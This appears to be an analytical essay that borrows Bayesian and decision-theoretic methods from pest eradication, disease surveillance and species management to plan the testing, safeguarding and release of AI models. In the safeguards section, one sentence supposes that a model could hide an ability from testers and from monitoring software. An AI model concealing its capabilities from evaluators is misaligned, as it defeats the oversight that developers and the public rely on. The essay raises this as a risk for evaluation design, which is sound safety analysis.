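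The lowest-cost calculation depends heavily on how people estimate the probability that the pest is still there. For bitterweed, an invasive plant, Regan and colleagues' method required three years of clean surveys. In *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, Rout and McCarthy (2008) got 11 years from the same data by estimating the probability from the pattern of past sightings, rather than from how detectable and persistent the weed was.

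Disagreements like that led to a third rule: choose a decision that is robust to error in the probability. *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species*, by Rout, Thompson and McCarthy (2009), sets a required level of performance and looks for the number of surveys that would still achieve it with the largest possible error in the probability. Managers should do at least as many surveys as the lowest-cost rule requires. The robust number doesn't depend on the cost of a false declaration, but it does depend on the required level of performance, which someone has to choose.

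The developer can do the same for sensitivity. Three independent clean tests bring the model below the release threshold only if each has a sensitivity of at least 0.66, which leaves little room for error in the assumed 0.70. Five tests are enough if each has a sensitivity of at least 0.48, and ten are enough at 0.28 or more. Extra tests therefore protect well against having overestimated the sensitivity of every test, but they don't protect against a blind spot.

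*Optimal surveillance strategy for invasive species management when surveys stop after detection* (Guillera-Arroita, Hauser and McCarthy, 2014) found that the best amount of searching for a pest rises with the odds that it is present and with the savings from finding it early. The best amount is highest when the pest is moderately easy to detect, because searching achieves little when detection is very unlikely, and a short search is enough when detection is easy. If this carries over to AI, the models that look most capable in other ways deserve the longest testing, provided the tests have a reasonable chance of finding something.

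### Pricing a catastrophe

All of this requires a number for the loss ratio, and many people doubt that anyone can supply one. Ramsey and colleagues call the lowest-cost rule theoretically sound but hard to apply even to pest eradication. Managers can estimate what it would cost to repeat the eradication, but they can't put a price on losing native species or their own reputation, the losses that worry them most.

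Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to estimate how much AI adds to the expected annual harm from each kind of attack. They multiply the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success, then compare the results with and without AI. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate of about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their own inputs, such as success rates, as illustrative. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too limited to support any figure.

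A tenfold uncertainty in the damage may not matter much. If the loss ratio could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000, a developer with independent tests can run five instead of three, which is enough for any ratio in that range. Similarly, in the Tokyo ant study, Sakamoto and colleagues varied the cost of an escape from 25 to 200 times the monthly cost of monitoring, and the best time to stop moved by only five months. When tests are cheap and keep adding evidence, running more of them is easier than agreeing on the size of the damage.

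This no longer works when the potential loss is vast. With a loss ratio of a million, the developer in the running example could release the model only if the test's blind spot covered fewer than about four in a million dangerous systems, which nobody could show. For dangers of this size, the main thing the developer learns from the calculation is that clean tests alone will never be enough. That is useful to know, but it doesn't require a precise estimate of the loss.

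Disagreement about priors is a similar problem. Readers with priors of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50 would want two, three and four independent clean tests respectively, so four would satisfy all of them. But if the test can't detect 20% of dangerous systems, no number of repeated tests would satisfy even the reader who started at 0.05, because that reader's estimate of the probability of danger would never fall below 0.0104, just above the threshold.

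### Releases that nobody can undo

New Zealand's managers can accept some false declarations because they can go back and treat a zone again. A developer can likewise withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. A mistake does more harm when it can't be reversed, so the same model should have a higher loss ratio, and a lower release threshold, if the developer plans to publish the weights.

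Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier on the expected harm. They set it to 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, below 1 for access limited to approved users, and potentially above 1 for published weights, which anyone can copy, retrain and strip of safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, the multipliers are 0.1, 1 and 3. The loss ratios in the running example become 10, 100 and 300, and the developer would need one independent clean test for limited access, three for public access and four to publish the weights. The developer could therefore open limited access after the first clean test and continue testing before a wider release.

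Withholding a model also carries risks. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a world in which attackers and defenders can both find substitutes for a withheld model, for example by stealing it or using a rival's. If attackers find substitutes faster, withholding gives them an advantage over defenders. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years. Commey stresses that such an advantage doesn't by itself make release the better choice, because release also helps attackers who could never have found a substitute.

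One compromise is to give the model to selected defenders before everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) finds, in a game-theoretic model, that this temporary gap improves welfare, while immediate public release produces a race in which neither side gains. However, its figures for AI capabilities are estimates that a panel of language models made from benchmark results. Commey adds that defenders get a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If deployment takes six months on average and the public release comes after six months, defenders would manage this only about half the time, assuming all the times are random in the way Commey's model supposes.

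Commey uses a model to compare four policies: controlled access, a head start for defenders, published weights with safeguards, and published weights with few restrictions. Each policy is best for some values of the inputs, and how often each is best depends strongly on the range of values the analyst allows. The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter, such as how quickly defenders can act, than for choosing a policy.

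### Who sets the loss ratio

Whoever calculates the expected cost may not bear all of it. In Commey's model, a private laboratory weighs its profit against only its own share of the harm. Suppose that the developer in the running example bears 10% of the harm from a dangerous release but the whole cost of a delay. Its loss ratio is then 10 instead of 100, so it will release the model after a single clean test, when there is still a 7% chance that the model is dangerous. This policy lowers the developer's expected cost from 0.80 to 0.60 but raises society's from 0.80 to 6.

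The developer's arithmetic in this example is correct, and it may have reported its tests honestly. More accurate testing wouldn't remove the conflict, since the two sides would still disagree about how much evidence was enough. Making the developer liable for more of the harm would help, as would letting a regulator set the loss ratio. A regulator could be too cautious, though, because the public may blame it for a dangerous release but will rarely notice the benefits lost to a delay.

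### Rules that avoid weighing costs

Some people would rather put the **burden of proof on the developer**, who must make a convincing case that the system is safe before releasing it. This gives the developer a reason to measure how sensitive its tests are. It also prevents the release of an untested model, which the expected-cost rule would allow if the prior were below 0.0099.

Someone still has to decide what counts as convincing evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that requires an adequate safety case before release, meaning evidence that safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level". It criticises the policy for not explicitly committing the developer to stop if the safeguards fall short, which leaves too much to the discretion of whoever is deciding at the time. *Assessing confidence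 in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that whoever makes a go or no-go decision needs to know how probable each consequence is under each choice. The decision therefore still requires estimates of probability, even if it doesn't require putting prices on the outcomes. If a developer can never prove that a capability is absent, a strict burden of proof would also keep safe models off the market indefinitely.

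A **worst-case rule** needs no probabilities. The worst result of releasing the model is a loss of 100 and the worst result of holding it back is a loss of 1, so the developer holds it back. No imperfect test can change that decision, so testing is worthless under this rule. Out of 100 models like the one in the example, the rule would hold back 80 safe ones. A developer that instead released models after five independent clean tests would release those 80, along with about one dangerous model for every 2,000 tested.

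A milder version still uses expected losses but calculates them from the most pessimistic plausible inputs. If the prior could be as high as 0.50 and the sensitivity as low as 0.50, the developer would need seven independent clean tests instead of three. The four extra tests seem worth running to avoid having to settle either number. But the developer also has to limit how pessimistic it will be about blind spots, because at a prior of 0.50 a blind spot of even 1% would rule out release.

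Regulators could also set a **risk limit**, a level of probability or expected harm that no release may exceed, whatever its benefits. Aviation and similar industries have long worked this way. Anterola and colleagues want all AI companies to share one limit, so that none can gain an advantage by choosing a looser one. They also want a common method of measuring risk that outsiders could audit. With a risk limit, nobody has to estimate how much is lost by delaying a release, but the limit will sometimes block a release that would have done more good than harm. Regulators also can't set a limit where the evidence is as thin as Anterola and colleagues found it to be for biological weapons.

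Limiting the risk from each model doesn't limit the total risk either. If developers released 100 models, each with a 0.0067 probability of being dangerous, and the errors were independent, there would be a 49% chance that at least one was dangerous. To keep that chance below 10%, the limit for each model would have to be about 0.001. In the running example, meeting that limit takes five independent clean tests instead of three.

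## What changes when a system's state can change between tests?

Suppose a developer has deployed 20 variants of a model, each adapted for a different customer, and one can carry out the network attack. The developer picks ten at random and tests each once. A perfect test would find the dangerous variant half the time, because it has a 50% chance of being among the ten. A test with a sensitivity of 0.70 would find it 35% of the time.

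Statisticians call this *sampling without replacement*, because the developer never picks the same variant twice. Each clean result from a perfect test rules out one variant, so after ten clean results the dangerous variant must be among the other ten. If the developer picked from all 20 every time, it would sometimes test the same variant again. Ten picks would then find the dangerous variant only 40% of the time, and 20 picks would find it 64% of the time.

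A variant that passes an imperfect test may still be dangerous. After ten variants pass a test with a sensitivity of 0.70, each still has a 2.3% chance of being the dangerous one, compared with 7.7% for each untested variant, so the next test should be on an untested one.

A real developer wouldn't know that any variant was dangerous. If it starts with a 0.20 probability that one of them is, ten clean results lower that to 0.14, and clean results from all 20 lower it to 0.070. A second clean round lowers it to 0.022 if its misses are independent of the first round's. Ramsey and colleagues describe the same practice in pest eradication, where the probability that the pest is absent after one round of surveillance becomes the prior for the next. Clean results accumulate because the variants haven't changed. Once the developer updates a variant, the old result applies to a version that customers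 no longer use.

### Belief that rises between tests

When a hazard can appear at any time, the developer has to update its belief in two steps. Between tests the belief rises, because a system that was safe may have become dangerous. With an arrival rate of λ per period,

new belief = b + (1 − b)λ

A clean test then lowers it, by Bayes' rule with no false alarms:

new belief = b(1 − s) / (1 − bs)

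Suppose the model in the running example has a 2% chance of acquiring the capability each month, and the developer tests it monthly and always gets a clean result.

| Clean tests so far | Frozen model, after the test | Changing model, just before the test | Changing model, just after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.20 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.0067 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
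| 4 | 0.0020 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.030 | 0.0093 |
| 6 | 0.0002 | 0.029 | 0.0089 |
| Many more | falls towards 0 | 0.029 | 0.0087 |

The estimated probability that the changing model is unsafe stops falling when its monthly increase equals its decrease after a clean test. Each month multiplies the probability that the model is safe by 1 − λ, and each clean test divides it by 1 − bs, where b is the probability that the model is unsafe just before the test. These effects cancel when bs = λ, so b settles at λ/s, which here is 0.02/0.70, or about 0.029.

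The belief that a frozen model has the capability falls below the release threshold of 0.0099 after three clean tests. For the changing model this takes five, and the belief then rises back above the threshold within two days of each test, if the capability is equally likely to arrive at any point in the month. If the developer used the same threshold to decide whether to keep the model available, the belief would be above it nearly all the time. Even a perfect test, which would bring the belief to zero each month, would keep it below the threshold for only about half the time until the next test. To keep the belief below the threshold, the developer would have to test more often or make the capability less likely to arrive.

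Old clean results also lose their value. If the developer stopped testing after the belief had settled, the belief would rise to 0.22 within a year, slightly higher than before the first test. The starting belief matters less with each clean test. After six, someone who began at 0.50 would be at 0.0095, compared with 0.0089 for someone who began at 0.20. So people who start with different beliefs about a changing system soon come to agree, provided they agree about the arrival rate.

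A blind spot in a test is more harmful when the system can change between tests than when it is frozen. If the test can never detect a fifth of the hazards that arrive, clean results can't reduce the probability that one of those hazards is present, so that probability grows over time. Even a developer who began certain that the model was safe would put the probability of an undetectable hazard at about 0.05 after a year of clean monthly tests, and about 0.18 after three years.

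### The ceiling on confidence

Polio surveillance in Australia has the same limit. Doctors there report children who develop sudden limb weakness, and laboratories test the children's stools for poliovirus. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) estimated that this system had about an 8% chance each month of detecting the virus if it had infected one person in 100,000. The paper put the virus's arrival rate at about 0.0028 a month, because no outbreak had taken hold in 360 months.

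Starting from a 50% probability that the country was free of polio, they calculated that five years without a detected case would raise it to 96.9% and ten years to 97.8%, where it would remain even after 20. More sensitive surveillance would raise this limit. If doctors had met the World Health Organization's targets for reporting cases and collecting samples, the probability would have reached 99.4% within three years and stayed there. The paper also gives the ratio λ/s but labels it the probability of freedom from infection, when its own figures show that it is the probability of infection.

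The estimated probability that a hazard is present can rise even when every test comes back clean. For a smaller outbreak, of one infection per million people, the monthly sensitivity was 0.9%. In the most pessimistic 5% of the simulations, 20 years without a detection lowered the probability of freedom from infection from 50% to about 25% or less. This happens when a hazard is more likely to arrive in a given month than the test is to find one already there. The estimated probability of a hazard then climbs towards 1, even if every result is clean.

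These calculations are only as accurate as the arrival rate they use. Watkins and colleagues also estimated that rate from its components. They assumed that travellers bring in the virus 100 times as often as anyone notices, but that only one introduction in 1,000 takes hold, which gave a rate about a fifth as high. The 2% a month in the running example is invented, and a developer would need a long record to support it. With the method used for the Australian record, 24 monthly checks that found no new hazard would give an average estimate of 3.8% a month, and it would take 48 to reach 2%. These estimates also assume that the checks would have caught any hazard that arrived.

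### How ecologists separate presence from detection

Ecologists have a standard way to estimate arrival and detection together. A *static occupancy model* contains two unknowns, the probability that a species is present at a site and the probability that one survey detects it there. Surveyors visit each site several times within a season. If a frog is present at a pond with probability ψ and each visit detects it with probability p, the chance of finding it on the first and third visits but not the second is

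ψ × p × (1 − p) × p

and the chance of never finding it in three visits is

ψ(1 − p)³ + (1 − ψ)

The ecologist can estimate p, the chance that a visit detects a frog that is there, from the ponds where some visits found the frog and others didn't, because the frog was evidently there on the visits that missed it. The ecologist can then use p to estimate how many of the ponds with no sightings also have frogs.

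MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating Site Occupancy, Colonization, and Local Extinction*, extended this to several seasons. Their *dynamic occupancy model* adds the probability that an empty site gains the species between seasons (colonisation) and the probability that an occupied one loses it (local extinction):

new occupancy = old occupancy × (1 − extinction) + (1 − old occupancy) × colonisation

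When extinction is zero, this formula gives the developer's rising belief. Hazards in AI systems can also disappear, for instance when retraining happens to remove one. If 5% of dangerous systems lost their hazard each month, the belief about an untested system would settle at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.05), or about 0.29, instead of rising towards 1.

One of their examples shows why the separation matters. Surveyors found tiger salamanders in 8 of 40 Minnesota ponds in 2000 and in 11 of 39 a year later, an apparent rise of 41%. But the chance of detecting salamanders on a visit to an occupied pond also rose, from 0.27 to 0.65. After adjusting for this, the model estimated occupancy at 28% in the first year and 29% in the second. Better detection explained nearly all of the apparent rise, though a real rise of about 10% also fitted the data reasonably well.

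Missed detections can also make a stable population appear to change. If surveyors overlook a pair of owls one year and find them the next, a simple count shows a departure and then an arrival. At 55 northern spotted owl territories in California, simple counts gave higher turnover than the model did, even though surveyors visited each territory about five times a season.

The method requires more than one survey in each period. With only one, an ecologist can't tell whether more sightings mean more animals or better surveys. Similarly, a developer who runs one evaluation per model version and improves the evaluation each time can't tell whether a higher score comes from a change in the model or in the evaluation.

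### When the state moves during the surveys

Both kinds of model assume *closure*, meaning that a site's state stays the same across the repeat surveys within a period. *Shifting Heights* compared the distribution of alpine marmots with a survey from 40 years earlier. Its model allowed sites to gain or lose marmots between the two periods, but not between visits within a period.

When closure fails, meaning that a site's state changes between visits, a static model's estimates can be far off. Suppose that birds occupy half the ponds on any given day and redistribute at random between two visits, and that surveyors always detect them. Surveyors will then find birds on both visits at a quarter of the ponds, on only one visit at half, and on neither at a quarter. The same pattern would result if birds lived at every pond and surveyors missed them half the time. A static model would therefore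 estimate occupancy at twice its true value and detection probability at half.

Rota, Fletcher and colleagues (2009), in *Occupancy estimation and the closure assumption*, found that sites can change state within the time many surveys take, which typically leads to overestimates of occupancy. According to *Co‐occurrence models fail to infer underlying patterns of avoidance and aggregation*, checking how well the model fits may not reveal the problem, because random movement can produce data that a static model fits well, as in the bird example, where it fits perfectly.

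Ecologists have two main responses. One is to survey within a shorter time. *Marsh bird occupancy of wetlands managed for waterfowl in the Midwestern USA* estimated detection by comparing several points in the same wetland during the same survey period, because birds may have been migrating through during the six-week season. The other is to define more clearly what the survey should measure. Valente, Jirinec and Leu (2024), in *Thinking beyond the closure assumption*, argue that the timing and spacing of surveys affect the estimates strongly but predictably, so researchers can design surveys around the process they want to measure. In the invented example, every pond may well have had birds at some time in the season. The static model's answer is wrong only as an estimate of how many ponds had birds on a given day.

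A developer breaks the closure assumption by pooling several months of tests of a chatbot whose instructions kept changing. If a failure was present in only some months, the pooled results would look like those of a constant failure that the test often missed. The error is more dangerous when every result is clean. A developer who treated five clean monthly tests as tests of one frozen model would estimate a 0.0006 probability that the failure is present, when the correct figure, with a 2% arrival rate, is 0.0093.

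### What is fixed in an AI system

A developer can satisfy the closure assumption by running all its repeat tests on one saved copy of the model, with the same instructions and tools. Ecologists have no equivalent. But users get the model together with everything built around it, most of which changes more often than the weights.

**New versions and fine-tuning** (further training on a narrower set of examples) change the model's weights, so a clean test result on the old weights is evidence about an earlier model. The developer can still use that result to estimate how likely the earlier model was to have the hazard, then raise the estimate to account for the chance that the new training introduced it. The size of the increase depends on the training. A customer's fine-tuning on its own product manuals presumably calls for a smaller increase than a new round of training on computer security.

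**Tools and memory** change what a system can do without changing its weights. Giving a command line to a model that could previously only write text might let it break into a network on its own. Memory lets a model use what it learned in one attempt in the next, so a test that starts each attempt afresh may be weak evidence of what a product with memory can do.

**Larger computing budgets** have a similar effect. Raising the token cap in AISI's simulated network attack can turn a model that always fails into one that sometimes succeeds, and better tools and a better procedure greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate against memory flaws. Both cases involve hacking, where such gains tend to be large, so gains elsewhere will probably be smaller. Neither case gives an arrival rate, because that also depends on how often someone finds such an improvement.

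**New users** can raise a failure rate without any change to the system. A model that fails on one legal question in 100 and almost never on anything else will fail far more often once law firms start using it.

Most of these changes happen on dates that the developer knows, which makes them easier to handle than a steady monthly risk. Suppose the same 2% monthly risk comes entirely from an update every three months, so each update has a 5.9% chance of introducing the capability. Two independent clean tests right after each update would then keep the belief at about 0.006 for the whole quarter, below the release threshold. With a steady risk, three tests a quarter leave it above the threshold most of the time. This doesn't work for changes that outsiders make, because nobody tells the developer when an attacker has built better software around a model.

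### A new danger or an old one found late

Suppose that after many clean months a test finds that the model can carry out the attack. Either the model has acquired the capability since the last test, or it already had it and the earlier tests missed it. In the running example, the probability that the model had the capability was 0.029 just before the test. About 0.020 of that was the chance that it had acquired the capability in the past month, and 0.009 was the chance that it already had it. So there is a 69% chance that the capability is new, assuming that misses are independent. The chance would be lower if the earlier tests had a blind spot that a better test has just uncovered.

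After wild poliovirus reappeared in Nigeria in 2016, genetic analysis helped to answer the same question. Nightingale and colleagues report that the virus was weakly related to one last seen in the region in 2013, which suggested that it had been spreading undetected for a long time rather than newly imported. This cast doubt on the surveillance. Conflict had made parts of the north-east inaccessible, but the usual measure of surveillance quality, the rate of reported limb weakness, had shown little sign of the gap because it stayed well above target in the vast majority of districts.

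A plant that survives as seeds in the soil can mislead surveyors in the same way. *Imperfect detection biases occupancy estimates in plants* (Wyngaarden and DeMarche, 2026) notes that when the plant comes up again, a survey may record a new colonisation at a site the species never left. More visits during the season when it was missed wouldn't have helped, because nothing was above ground. An ability that a model shows only with a tool nobody has built yet is similarly hidden.

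AI developers can often check whether a system has changed or an earlier test missed something by running this year's test on last year's model. If the old version also carries out the attack, it already had the capability and the discovery is late. If it fails the new test while the current version succeeds, something has probably changed. This comparison requires the developer to have kept the old instructions and tools as well as the weights. *The Optimal Number of Surveys when Detectability Varies* (Moore, McCarthy and colleagues, 2014) notes that detection rates in species surveys vary unpredictably between visits to the same site, depending on the conditions, the observer and how active the species is. Results of AI tests also vary with the operator and the random seed, so developers should run the comparison several times rather than rely on one success and one failure.

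The two cases call for different updates. A late discovery means the test is less sensitive than the developer thought, which affects every model the test has cleared. Suppose a second, frozen model had passed three tests, leaving a belief of 0.0067. If the developer now lowers its estimate of the sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.40, the belief about the second model rises to 0.051, five times the release threshold, even though that model has not changed. Repeating the same test would help little if the misses are persistent.

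If the capability is new, the earlier clean results were probably right and the estimate of sensitivity can stand, but the arrival rate should go up. Doubling it to 4% a month would double the belief just before each test, to 0.057, for models that undergo the same kind of change. The frozen model would stay at 0.0067. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)* gives an example involving a viral disease of sheep and goats. The researchers had assumed that the disease would enter Georgia or Armenia either once in 100 years or once in 20. After it turned up in Georgia in March 2024, eight years after the previous outbreak there, they considered a further value for the rate of introduction.

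When a better tool lets a model with unchanged weights carry out an attack, whether the system changed or the tests missed something depends on what the developer had claimed. If it claimed that the model couldn't carry out the attack with the tools in the product, the claim was true, and adding the tool changed the system. If it claimed that nobody could get the model to carry out the attack, the claim was false from the start. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can test each tool before connecting it, although users can still connect the model to their own software. Ramsey and colleagues recommend that pest managers continue surveillance after declaring a zone free of a pest, partly because any survivors will breed and become easier to find. Developers can't count on a missed capability becoming easier to find in the same way, because although more people will try to use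 it, the first to succeed may not report it.

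## How can testing, safeguards and release be planned together?

A developer usually has several decisions to make about a model, and each one affects the next. In the running example, one clean test can't justify release, so the first test is worth running only if the developer is prepared to run more. How many more depends on which safeguards could protect against dangers the tests might have missed. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a way to work out these decisions together. It describes someone who acts repeatedly on a system whose true state they can't see.

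### The parts of a POMDP

*A primer on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs)* (Chadès, Pascal and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using a small population of Sumatran tigers that may have died out. Each year the reserve's managers can protect the tigers, survey for them or do nothing. The developer's problem has the same parts.

| Part | The developer | The tigers |
|---|---|---|
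| States | Hazard present or absent | Tigers present or locally extinct |
| Actions | Test, release or hold back | Protect, survey or do nothing |
| Transitions (how the state changes) | None, because the model is frozen | Tigers die out with probability 0.058 a year if protected, 0.10 if not |
| Signals | A test finds a hazard that is present with probability 0.70 | A survey finds surviving tigers with probability 0.78; in other years somebody sees one with probability 0.01 |
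| Costs and benefits | 0.05 per test, 100 for releasing a dangerous model, 1 for holding back a safe one | Surviving tigers are worth 175 a year; protection costs 18.8 and a survey 10.8 |
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.95 a year |

Neither problem has false alarms. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The *discount factor* sets how much a later cost or benefit counts compared with one now. At 0.95 a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about 60% of the same benefit today. The developer's tests take weeks, so discounting would make little difference.

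If people could see the state, both problems would be easy. The managers would protect the tigers until they died out and then stop, and the developer would release every safe model and no dangerous one. Chadès and colleagues advise solving this easy version first, since a POMDP is unnecessary if the same action is best in every state.

### Why the belief is enough

In principle, the best action could depend on everything that has happened so far. The tiger managers choose among three actions and get one of two signals each year, so there are more than 60 million possible histories over ten years, too many for anyone to list in a plan.

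In 1965 K. J. Åström proved that a decision-maker can choose the best action from its current belief about the state, without keeping the full history. Future costs and signals depend on the present state and future actions, so the past matters only as evidence about the present state, and the belief already contains that evidence. The developer therefore has to track only one number, updating it by Bayes' rule after each result.

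This works only if the list of states includes everything that affects future signals. Suppose the test has the blind spot described earlier, so it can never detect 20% of dangerous systems. After three clean runs, the developer's belief that the model is dangerous is 0.048. Another developer might hold the same belief about a model that nobody has tested. If both models are dangerous, the next run has less than a 1% chance of detecting the first and a 70% chance of detecting the second. The developer therefore needs a probability for each of three states (absent, present and detectable, present and undetectable) rather than just "present" and "absent".

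### The five-test plan

A *policy* specifies an action for every belief. The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. If V(b) is the lowest expected cost that the developer can achieve starting from belief b, then

V(b) = minimum over actions of [expected cost now + γ × expected V(next belief)]

where γ is the discount factor. The last term is an average over the signals that the action could produce, weighted by their probabilities. For the developer, the equation becomes

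V(b) = min{100b, 1 − b, 0.05 + (1 − 0.7b) × V(b′)}

The three terms are the losses from releasing, holding back and testing. A test comes back clean with probability 1 − 0.7b, and a clean result lowers the belief that the model is dangerous from b to b′. If the test finds the hazard, the developer holds the model back, which adds no further loss because the model is dangerous.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so the usual method is to start with a rough answer and improve it. If the developer could run no tests, its best choice from a belief of 0.20 would be to hold the model back, with an expected loss of 0.80. Putting that answer into the right-hand side allows for one test, and repeating the step allows for two. The expected loss stays at 0.80 both times because two clean tests are too few to justify release. Allowing for three tests lowers it to 0.674, four to 0.336 and five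 to 0.263, but allowing for more doesn't lower it further.

| Clean tests before release | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of a dangerous release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.540 | 0.674 |
| 4 | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.336 |
| 5 | 0.214 | 0.049 | 0.263 |
| 6 | 0.254 | 0.015 | 0.269 |
| 7 | 0.294 | 0.004 | 0.299 |

The best plan is to run up to five tests, stop if one finds the hazard, and release the model if all five are clean. That is two more tests than the release threshold requires. The fifth test costs 0.05 and lowers the expected cost of release by 0.14, but a sixth would lower it by only 0.04. If each test cost 0.01 instead, the best plan would be to run up to seven.

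The same equation gives the best action for any other starting probability that the model is dangerous. Below about 0.0007, the developer should release the model without testing. Between 0.0007 and 0.885, it should test. Above 0.885, it should hold the model back without testing, because a series of tests would probably detect a danger and would cost more than holding it back immediately.

Two-state problems usually divide the belief scale into ranges like these because the expected cost of any fixed plan is a straight line when plotted against belief. Each plan has one expected cost if the model is dangerous and another if it is safe. For the five-test plan these are 0.314 and 0.25, so its expected cost at belief b is 0.314b + 0.25(1 − b). V(b) is the lowest line at each belief, and any one line can be lowest over only a single stretch of the scale. Plans with five, six and seven tests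 all begin with a test, so their stretches join into one range for testing. In more complicated problems, plans that begin with the same action can be best in two separate stretches, so one range per action is common but not guaranteed.

### Adding a safeguard

Suppose the developer can also release the model with safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm from a dangerous model. The safeguards sometimes block harmless requests, which we count as a loss of 0.05. Both figures are invented. If misses are independent, the best next step depends on the belief as follows.

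| Belief that the hazard is present | Best next step |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0006 | Release without safeguards |
| 0.0006 to 0.007 | Release with safeguards, without more tests |
| 0.007 to 0.89 | Test |
| Above 0.89 | Hold back |

Starting from 0.20, the developer now runs three tests instead of five and then releases the model with safeguards, for an expected loss of 0.228. Safeguards and tests partly replace each other here, and using both lowers the expected loss only a little from the 0.263 for tests alone.

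They are much more useful together when the test has a blind spot.

| What the developer can use | Independent misses | 20% of dangerous systems undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Hold back, 0.80 | Hold back, 0.80 |
| Tests only | Five tests, then release, 0.263 | Hold back untested, 0.80 |
| Safeguards only | Hold back, 0.80 | Hold back, 0.80 |
| Tests and safeguards | Three tests, then release with safeguards, 0.228 | Two tests, then release with safeguards, 0.560 |

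In the right-hand column, a developer who assessed tests and safeguards separately would conclude that neither was worth having. Without safeguards, no number of clean test results could justify release. Without tests, a belief of 0.20 is too high for release even after safeguards prevent 90% of the harm. Using both lowers the expected cost from 0.80 to 0.56, because the tests remove most of the dangerous models they can detect and the safeguards limit the harm from the rest.

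This depends on the safeguards preventing at least 84% of the harm from hazards that the test can't detect. Below that, holding the model back is the better choice. If the test misses an attack because the test stops too early, the safeguards may still block that attack once the model is in use. But a model that hides an ability from testers might also hide it from monitoring software, in which case both protections would fail for the same reason.

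### When to give up on a species

Ecologists have used POMDPs for this kind of decision for years. *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* (Williams and Brown, 2022) lists 21 applications in fisheries, forestry, pest control and the protection of rare species.

Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues (2008), in *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species*, asked what managers should do when nobody has seen a rare animal for some time. They could keep protecting it, search for it instead, or give up and spend the money on something else. For the Sumatran tiger, the best policy is to protect for 12 years after the last sighting, then survey for three years, and then give up if the surveys find nothing. Any sighting restarts the 12 years.

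The first table shows why the protection lasts so long. After 12 years without a sighting, the probability that tigers survive is still 0.47. Almost all of the fall from 1 comes from the yearly risk of extinction, because managers who are protecting tigers would rarely see one even if some were there. Surveys are much more informative, and three in a row without a sighting lower the probability to 0.14, then 0.03, then 0.006.

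The managers can't survey and protect the tigers in the same year, and a year without protection nearly doubles the risk of extinction. While the tigers are probably still there, that risk outweighs what a survey would reveal, so it makes sense to wait 12 years for one, even though it costs less than a year of protection. Eve McDonald-Madden, one of the researchers, told Decision Point (2008), a magazine about environmental decisions, that the length of the protection period was counterintuitive. The magazine also says that people value a species differently, and a different value would change the number of years.

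The developer in the running example should test the model before releasing it, whereas the tiger managers should start protecting the tigers before they survey. Both plans keep protection in place while the answer is uncertain. A developer can test a model while holding it back, so it doesn't have to give up protection to get information.

### Acting without confirmation

*Prevent, search or destroy?* considers black rats that might invade Barrow Island, off Western Australia. Managers can spend money on quarantine to keep rats out, surveillance to find them, and control to kill them. The study found that acting on an uncertain belief that rats are present is often better than paying for surveillance to confirm it. Surveillance alone was never the best choice, although it was often worth combining with quarantine or control. These results depend partly on the island's circumstances. Spending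 everything on control was often best because quarantine didn't seem very effective and rats confined to one part of the island would do relatively little damage.

*Optimally managing under imperfect detection* reaches a similar conclusion about branched broomrape, a parasitic plant in South Australia. Managers can fumigate the soil or plant crops that the weed can't live on, which is cheaper but less effective. At sites away from the centre of the infestation, the best policy depends on how easy the weed is to detect. If it is easy to detect, managers should fumigate in the year they find it and then monitor. If it is hard to detect, they should plant those crops in the years when they don't find it, because finding nothing is weak evidence that the weed has gone.

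Haight and Polasky (2010), in *Optimal control of an invasive species with imperfect information*, modelled a pest at one of three levels: absent, moderate or high. The best policy was to do nothing when the pest was probably absent, treat when it was probably present, and monitor in between. Free, error-free monitoring lowered expected costs by 20–30% compared with no monitoring. This is the most that monitoring could save in their example, and a real system would save less because it costs money and makes mistakes.

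The timing of monitoring also matters. Fackler and Haight (2014), in *Monitoring as a partially observable decision problem*, rebuilt the same model but changed when managers observe the pest's level. In the original, managers observe it after the year's treatment and spread, just before their next decision. If they observe it before that year's changes instead, the information is out of date by the time they can use it, and expected costs rise by 7–10%. The equivalent for a developer is testing an AI model before its last round of training instead of after.

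Fackler and Haight also corrected a mistake in Haight and Polasky's earlier paper, which assumed that managers with two free but imperfect monitoring systems would always use the one that identified each level correctly more often. The other system is better when managers hold certain beliefs about the current level, and letting them choose between the two lowers expected costs, though only by about half a percent. Likewise, when AI tests can give false alarms, the more accurate test isn't always more useful. Among tests without false alarms, the more sensitive one is always at least as informative.

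Even a perfect count can be nearly useless. *Which States Matter?* (Nicol and Chadès, 2012) studied sea otters off the coast of Washington state, where oil spills threaten them. Managers should bring in more otters when there are few, and reduce the damage from spills when there are many. The best action changes at about 497 otters, and knowing the exact number helps only near that point. Over 20 to 40 simulated years, managers who ignored errors in their counts did as well as those who allowed for them, because the otters recovered quickly from mistakes. Ignoring errors can do more harm in fisheries. Williams and Brown cite the Argentine hake fishery, which can collapse under harvest rules that assume perfect measurements.

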